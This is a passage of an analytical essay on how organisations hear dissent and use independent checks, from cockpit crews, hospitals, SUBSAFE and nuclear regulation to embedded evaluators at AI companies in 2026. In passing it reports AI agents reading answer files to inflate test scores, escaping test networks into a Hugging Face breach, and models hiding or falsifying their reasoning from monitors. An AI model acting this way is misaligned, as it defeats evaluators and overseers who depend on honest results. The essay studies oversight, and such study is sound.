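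The authority gradient is the difference in status that makes a junior person reluctant to contradict a senior one. A simulator study published in 1971 showed how strong it could be. Captains subtly feigned incapacitation during the final approach, and in about a quarter of the flights the first officer did not take over before the simulated aircraft hit the ground. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents involving crew errors and found that in 31 of them someone had failed to notice or challenge another crew member's mistake. The Board did not count how often this happens on flights that land safely, so the figure does not show how much these failures raise the risk of an accident.

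### From hint to action

After a NASA workshop in 1979, airlines began to teach crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people and information available. United introduced the first full programme in 1981. Captains practised asking for opinions before giving their own, and junior officers practised stating a concern plainly and repeating it if nothing changed.

The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu found that captains tended to give commands when they wanted a colleague to act, while first officers tended to hint. A hint is polite because the senior person can ignore it without refusing anything, which is also why it fails. The pilot and psychologist Robert Besco proposed four escalating steps for a junior officer, known as PACE: probe, alert, challenge, emergency.

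The steps are easy to apply to other work. In the earlier example, an agent solved far more exercises than its evaluators expected. Suppose the team leader wants to send the result to the executives that afternoon, but a junior evaluator suspects that the agent found the answers.

| Step | What she might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Could the agent read the folder with the answers?" |
| Alert | "Three transcripts show it opening that folder." |
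| Challenge | "We shouldn't report this number. I suggest we close the folder and run the test again." |
| Emergency | "I'm withdrawing my approval and telling the release committee why." |

An evaluator can start at any step, but she should start at the last if an agent is attacking a real company. In a cockpit, that step can mean taking the controls. An evaluator's options at the last step depend on whether her company has given her stop-work authority, a standing right to halt a job that looks unsafe.

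Airlines adopted crew resource management as standard training without proof that it prevents crashes. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews liked the training and usually behaved better after it. They could not tell whether it had reduced accidents, which are too rare for most studies to detect a change. Pilots often cite United flight 232, which lost all its flight controls in 1989. The captain let an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger work the throttles, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. The captain credited the training, but nobody can know how the crew would have done without it.

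A course on speaking up may also do little by itself. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on challenging colleagues either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it first were no more likely to challenge a surgeon's poor decision. The workshop taught them what to say, but they still had to judge how the surgeon would react.

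### Edmondson's hospital units and work teams

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared eight hospital units in research published in 1996, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Error rates differed about tenfold between units, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. This unexpected result led her to the problem.

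She suspected that staff in these units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor her survey results, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed errors. His ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. The study covered only eight units, and nobody could count the hidden mistakes. Still, it is a good reason not to reward a team simply for having few recorded problems. An AI company that did so could teach its evaluators to stop recording them.

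Edmondson then studied 51 teams at an American furniture manufacturer, surveying more than 400 people. Her 1999 paper popularised the term "psychological safety", meaning a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished or held against the speaker. She measured it by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that mistakes on their team were often held against them. Teams that felt safer did more to learn, by asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing their assumptions, and people outside the team who received its work rated its performance higher. Teams also felt safer when their leaders coached them and the company gave them the information and resources they needed.

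A team's confidence that it could do the job did not predict learning once Edmondson accounted for psychological safety. This matters for very able teams, whose members may be sure of their skill and still afraid to look ignorant. The survey covered one company at one time, so good performance might also have made people feel safe. More safety may not always be better, since Liat Eldor and colleagues (2023) found that very high levels went with worse performance on routine tasks.

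### Sixteen surgical teams learning a new operation

Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano (2001) studied skilled teams learning an unfamiliar procedure, a situation closer to AI development. In ordinary heart surgery, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone and closes the main artery with a clamp that everyone can see. The new method used a small cut between the ribs, and a balloon threaded up from the groin blocked the artery from inside. The surgeon could not see the balloon, so an anaesthetist followed it on an ultrasound screen while others watched the blood pressure. If the balloon moved, they had to tell the surgeon at once.

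Teams from 16 hospitals took the same three-day course. The researchers interviewed 165 people and compared how well each hospital had established the operation. The surgeon's actions as a leader were a much better explanation of which teams succeeded than the hospital's fame, the surgeon's seniority or strong support from management, none of which explained it.

In the teams that learned the new operation, surgeons chose colleagues partly for how well they worked with others and told them why the operation depended on them. These teams held a practice session before the first patient, kept the same members for the early operations and discussed the results afterwards. The surgeons also admitted that they could be wrong. One told his team, "I need to hear from you because I'm likely to miss things." At a hospital that struggled, the surgeon thought his main task was to train himself. A staff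 member elsewhere said that anyone who saw a problem had a duty to speak up, but that he would pick his moment and go through the surgeon's assistant.

The study measured whether hospitals adopted the operation, not whether more patients lived, and successful teams may have remembered their leaders more kindly. Still, it suggests leaders need to ask for challenge before the work begins and explain what each person can see that the leader cannot. For example, the head of an AI evaluation could tell the network engineer that nobody else would recognise an unusual connection.

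### Unspoken rules and borrowed dissent

People may keep quiet even under a leader who has never punished anyone. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed 190 employees of a large technology company and then ran further studies with other workers, published in 2011. They found that people carry beliefs about speaking up from one job to the next and seldom test them. They identified five:

- The boss is attached to the way things are, so criticism of the work is criticism of the boss.
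- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms your career.

Detert and Edmondson found that people who held these beliefs more strongly spoke up less, even after controlling for how their current manager behaved. An open-door policy may therefore change little, because employees who hold these beliefs never use it and so don't find out that they are wrong.

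The belief that people need solid data before they raise a concern is especially harmful in work on new AI models. A person who reads transcripts may suspect that an agent is behaving strangely long before she can show it, and the test may be over by the time she has proof. Managers at the Challenger teleconference enforced a similar rule when they asked engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. A team leader can counter this belief by asking at each meeting for concerns that nobody can yet support with data, and by giving someone time to look into them.

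Some organisations try to overcome silence by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they really think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups containing a devil's advocate with groups in which someone sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better ideas. The devil's advocate was less effective even when the group knew that she privately held the view she was arguing. Nemeth also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side.

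An assigned critic can still be better than none. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used structured opposition made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement, but their members were less happy. For an AI company, appointing someone to argue against a release is therefore a weak substitute for asking the person who already opposes it. A pre-mortem may work better because it lets a real dissenter speak without first declaring opposition.

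### Deferring to expertise when nobody has much

Once people speak, someone has to decide whose view counts most. On an aircraft carrier, an officer who is also a pilot watches each aircraft come in from beside the landing area. If he signals the pilot to abandon the landing, the pilot must do so, even if the pilot outranks him. Unlike the pilot, he can see both the aircraft's path and the state of the deck. His authority covers only this decision and ends when the approach does.

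Deference to expertise works here because the Navy decided in advance what knowledge the decision requires, and because the officer has watched thousands of landings and learned within seconds whether he was right. Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish expertise from experts. The decision belongs to the person who knows most about the landing in progress, even though a senior specialist may know more about landings in general.

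AI developers can rarely identify the person who knows most about a problem as easily as a high-reliability organisation (HRO) can. Nobody has years of experience with a newly trained model, and knowledge of it is split among the engineers who know what it was rewarded for, the evaluators who know what it did in tests, and the security staff who know what it could reach. Passing a decision to front-line staff helps only if they have the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's handling of its agents' message board shows what can go wrong. In June the company let the on-call staff closest to the problem judge whether the test should stop, much as an HRO might, but there is no public sign that they knew what another team had seen in May.

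A company could list in advance the kinds of knowledge a decision needs, then ask each person who has some of that knowledge what they have seen and what they cannot rule out. Before restarting a test after an outage, for example, it might want to hear from a security responder, someone who has read the agents' recent transcripts and someone who knows how the model was trained. A majority vote would settle their disagreements poorly, because one of them may have seen something the others have not. This procedure is an inference from the carrier studies, and no trial has tested it.

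### From exit agreements to whistleblower law

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disclose certain information or criticise the company. According to TechRepublic, anyone who broke the agreement could allegedly lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth far more than their salary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and that the company would change the agreement.

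About two weeks later, on 4 June, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators or independent experts, support a culture of open criticism and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. Every signer who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

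Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from staff achieve little without public support, and doubted that companies would enforce what the signers wanted. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave another reason for pessimism, a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. These companies hired teams of idealistic people to build safeguards, lost interest in their work as commercial pressure grew, and responded to public criticism by dissolving the teams and announcing that the work was now everyone's job.

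California did later write part of what the signers wanted into law. Senate Bill 53, the state's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026 and bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

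The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report, and inform directors and senior officers of such reports at least every three months. An employee who hears nothing back may decide that speaking up was pointless, so the monthly update could matter as much as the anonymity.

The law's main gap is that its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered, although other California law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. An employee with an early, uncertain worry may not be able to say that it shows a specific and substantial danger,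 which brings back the belief that you need solid data before raising a concern.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI law. Its safety chapter includes a measure on "healthy risk culture", which lists signs of such a culture. These include that staff can challenge decisions about serious risks, and that those who assess risk have enough independence. Anonymous surveys should also show that staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so, and staff should be using the internal reporting channels and seeing the company act on what they report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

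This is close to what Edmondson measured, and better than counting policies. But companies run their own surveys and need not publish the answers. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, with an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy of the same year, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. Neither document shows how often staff use these channels or what happens when they do.

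### Pacing the Frontier

Outsiders mostly hear about a concern when the person who raised it was not satisfied with the response. If an evaluator persuades her manager to postpone a test, the press is unlikely to report it. Public letters and resignations are therefore better evidence of where internal discussion failed than of how often it works. OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest example of criticism changing a company's decision, and Altman promised the change only after the agreements became public.

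The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was unusual because company leaders signed it alongside employees. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. They were most worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

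All 1,134 people who signed the open letter on its first day worked for companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number eventually reached 1,386. The day after signing opened, thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Even so, akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 267 anonymous signers, almost a quarter of that day's total. Some may have feared online abuse or wanted privacy. But if any withheld their names for fear of their employer, they thought it risky to agree publicly with their own chief executive.

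A letter can also show people that others share their view. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but made only about a quarter as many of these errors when one other person gave the right one. Staff at Google and OpenAI used this reasoning in a separate letter against government pressure over military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their statement that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

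It is hard to say what the letter "Pacing the Frontier" changed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern, including the letter. Altman gave a different reason, though both accounts could be true. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), he said that the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

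### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon thought researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this choice alone.

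Two research leaders at Anthropic replied to the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, agreed publicly, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that concern among employees increased with seniority.

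The authority gradient doesn't explain this case well. At Tenerife the captain did not share his engineer's doubt, whereas some senior people at Anthropic apparently share the worry and say so openly. They say they continue because a less careful company would take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone. Psychological safety can help people voice concerns, but it doesn't address this reason for continuing.

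Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO. Given the timing, the attention Coxon drew may have helped. But Pachocki had already argued for slowing down two days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei had signed the July letter, so Coxon did not have to persuade either company's leadership to support the idea.

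Coxon's evidence is limited. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He feared that pressure to move fast could make teams cut corners. He was giving his judgement about where the industry was heading, not exposing a hidden act, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This makes it unlikely that he was promoting the company for profit. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his criticism was unlikely to raise their value.

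Others questioned how spontaneous Coxon's campaign was. The news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm linked to prominent AI safety advocates had helped arrange his interviews, and said it had seen an email offering him for one the day after he resigned. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon had replied, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions, and that the report did not dispute what he had said about AI. If Pirate Wires' report is accurate, his denial was misleading, which is a reason to be careful with his account of himself but has no bearing on what Hubinger and Marks said.

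Critics quoted by the Financial Express object more broadly that forecasts of extinction are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. This is a fair complaint about a bare figure such as 10%, which reflects personal judgement. It is less convincing against claims about the present, such as Hubinger's claim that Anthropic, his company, has no plan for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic could answer that claim by publishing a plan.

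### Staff concerns about unreleased models

By November the disagreement was about whether companies should release their next models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix this. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

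Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that they would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Its statement does not address the complaint about executives, but it is a good answer to anyone who thinks internal use is safe, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

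Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but few compared with the 1,386 people who signed the July letter, and some of the sources may not have worked at the companies. They gave no names, and the article contains no test results that outsiders could check. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the companies their chips, dismissed such fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. He also said that the companies should close if their models proved unsafe. The congressman Greg Casar said in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, which would at least let people question them.

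Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) noted that, on the day of the article, neither company had said it would stop releasing models. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already mentioned a pre-training delay in its reply to Mills, so the article probably did not cause it. Arguments inside the company may have caused it, but nobody has said so publicly.

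Companies could make this easier to judge by publishing how many safety concerns their staff raised each year, how many led to a change in a test, a training run or a release, and how long staff waited for an answer. They could leave out names and technical details. As with Edmondson's hospitals, though, the company reporting the most concerns might be the one where people felt safest raising them.

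## Independent checks on the people doing the work

Even employees who speak up share their colleagues' deadlines, and often their assumptions. Before its models reached the internet during tests, Anthropic had assumed that the network was sealed, so its evaluators had no doubts to raise. An outsider who has no reason to mind a delay can help just by asking for proof of something the team has stopped thinking about, even if she is no cleverer or braver than they are.

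The value of an independent check depends heavily on how an organisation sets it up, especially on who appoints and pays the checkers, what they can see and what they can block.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably burst and that the flooding had caused the reactor to shut down. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% were below standard. If the other joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

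That December the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme covering only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help the vessel recover from flooding. The Navy does not count work on any of these parts as done until it has "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of a measurement or test that someone else can verify.

The Navy also divides authority over the work. A programme manager controls the budget and schedule. Separate engineers, who hold what the Navy calls technical authority, set the requirements and decide which departures from them are acceptable. The manager can choose only among options these engineers have approved. A safety and quality office then audits the evidence. The Navy pays and appoints them all, but the engineers and auditors do not answer to the manager whose schedule they might delay. They can see all the records and keep a submarine from diving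 until it passes.

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because most of the earlier losses came before 1946, on much cruder boats.

SUBSAFE depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for at least 240 steel castings, many of them for submarine hulls. The fraud lasted until a colleague training to replace her noticed suspicious results.

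### What the Columbia board asked of NASA

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 cited SUBSAFE as a model for NASA. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had tried three times to get pictures of the wing that foam had struck, but managers did not pursue the requests. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and the programme could waive its own technical requirements.

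The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. This last power may matter most, because managers had seen no reason to stop flying when foam strikes were classed as a maintenance problem. NASA set up a similar authority before shuttle flights resumed in 2005 and later reorganised it.

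An AI company could copy this design without revealing its secrets to outsiders. For example, it could give engineers outside the training and product teams the sole right to waive the rule that a test network must be sealed, and to decide whether an agent's odd behaviour is an incident. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend letting safety staff delay a release without being overruled by the managers trying to ship it, and requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing.

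### Peer review in the nuclear industry

After Three Mile Island, American utilities feared that another accident at any nuclear plant could close all of them. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund through dues and oversee through a board of their own executives. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches people work, inspects equipment and records, and questions managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

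INPO does not publish the ratings, but it reports them to the utility's chief executive and reveals them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly motivated executives to improve. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when setting premiums.

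INPO cannot shut a plant. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the utility's board that its recovery plan did not address failures in senior management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator behind it.

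Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its own oversight during this period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to INPO.

INPO's design would be hard to transfer to AI. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer could not use what he learned to take customers. AI developers compete directly, and much of their advantage lies in methods that a skilled visitor would recognise. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's released models in 2025, but this required far less trust than inviting a rival's engineers to watch a training run. The insurance part of the design may be easier to copy, since an insurer could demand an inspection by people who don't work for a competitor.

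### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Federal rules require the utility to give them a free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The rules also forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It also forbids them to own shares in the companies it regulates.

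Industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget, so a regulator can be independent even when the companies it inspects pay for it. The important difference is that a utility, unlike an ordinary customer, cannot choose its inspector or withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding.

Resident inspectors report problems to the NRC, which can order a shutdown but does not always do so. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. NRC managers instead let it run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel lid, leaving only a liner about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. Neither the resident inspectors nor INPO had caught the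 damage.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so American law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing chose, paid and managed the roughly 1,500 employees who worked under this arrangement, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

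Their work included MCAS, software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. As Barkett and colleagues recount, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and each time someone assessed the change as acceptable. Investigators later found that the FAA had never received complete information about the final version. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

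Boeing's delegates had full access as employees and the formal power to refuse approval, but their position was weak because they depended on the company for their jobs. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new delegate itself and made it illegal for companies to interfere with delegates' work. The debate about AI evaluators has concentrated on access, but Boeing's case suggests that evaluators' independence from the developer matters too.

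### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

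The companies were slower to give up control over what evaluators could publish. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

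A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work there. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. METR keeps the team's work hidden from its other researchers, including any who collaborate with Anthropic.

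OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists further restrictions.

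| Evaluator and host | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrower access; needs approval to publish |
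| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months testing whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to, and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
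| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

The companies chose all these evaluators, and under the published terms no evaluator can stop a training run or a release. The evaluators therefore exert influence mainly by publishing, so redaction rules matter more to them than to an NRC inspector, whose agency can close the plant. METR has fairly strong rights over redactions at Anthropic. If it thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the missing text.

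OpenAI's arrangement falls further short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule would discourage anyone with something awkward to report, and it could leave assessors unaware of important facts. Before the Hugging Face breach, separate groups of OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, and an assessor limited to approved employees might have met none of them.

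OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo also secured the right to disclose the limits it worked under, so readers of its report will be able to judge what it could have missed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right, since an employee would not have ordinary access if her colleagues needed approval before talking to her.

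Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected that METR was too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He wrote before the companies published any terms, and METR's publication rights address part of his criticism. They do not address the point about revocation, because Anthropic offered the access voluntarily.

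How to fund independent evaluation is also unsettled, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating advanced AI. The investment could train many more evaluators, but a firm that has spent a billion dollars on this work would have a strong reason to keep its main client happy.

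### Investigating after an accident

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much even unpaid investigators depend on their host. According to The Indian Express, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had noticed gaps. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

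Barkett and colleagues suggest an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA and the industry. The Board cannot ground aircraft or change rules, but it publishes its findings and has a legal right to evidence, so an airline cannot limit how long investigators stay. An AI equivalent could improve on the present arrangement without the power to stop training.

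### Voluntary audits and legal duties

The White House accord that Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. The accord is voluntary, one page long, and does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but without a specified method, a company that chose a sympathetic auditor and showed it few documents could make the same claim.

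Illinois's audit law requires developers to be audited, which makes the checks harder to abandon after an unwelcome report. But the requirement may achieve little if developers can choose their auditors and replace any who become too strict.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. The study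 is still the best evidence here that changing who appoints and pays the auditor can change what the auditor reports. A state could charge AI developers a fee and assign the auditors itself.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation should require embedded evaluators with employee-like access, as well as risk assessments and outside testing. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would do the testing, and regulators could block a model's release, its use inside the company or even its training if they judged the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This is much closer to the nuclear model, in which an inspector watches the work and a public body can order it to stop.

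Much would depend on undecided details, especially who would choose and pay the evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would carry them out and judge whether a report was good enough. He thinks a company could satisfy a reporting rule while ignoring its purpose, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this problem by comparing what a company files with what its engineers do.

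### Whether outsiders know enough

The strongest practical objection to independent checks is that only developers understand their models well enough to judge them. Barkett and colleagues accept much of this, arguing that people learn to evaluate advanced AI by building it, so expertise collects inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind each year. Evaluators who don't understand the training process might demand useless tests or miss the dangerous part of a report, but those who do have quite possibly worked for a developer and may hope to do so again.

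Part of the gap comes from access to evidence rather than ability. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this evidence through other work. An expert without any of this evidence could not have checked the company's conclusions properly, however much she knew.

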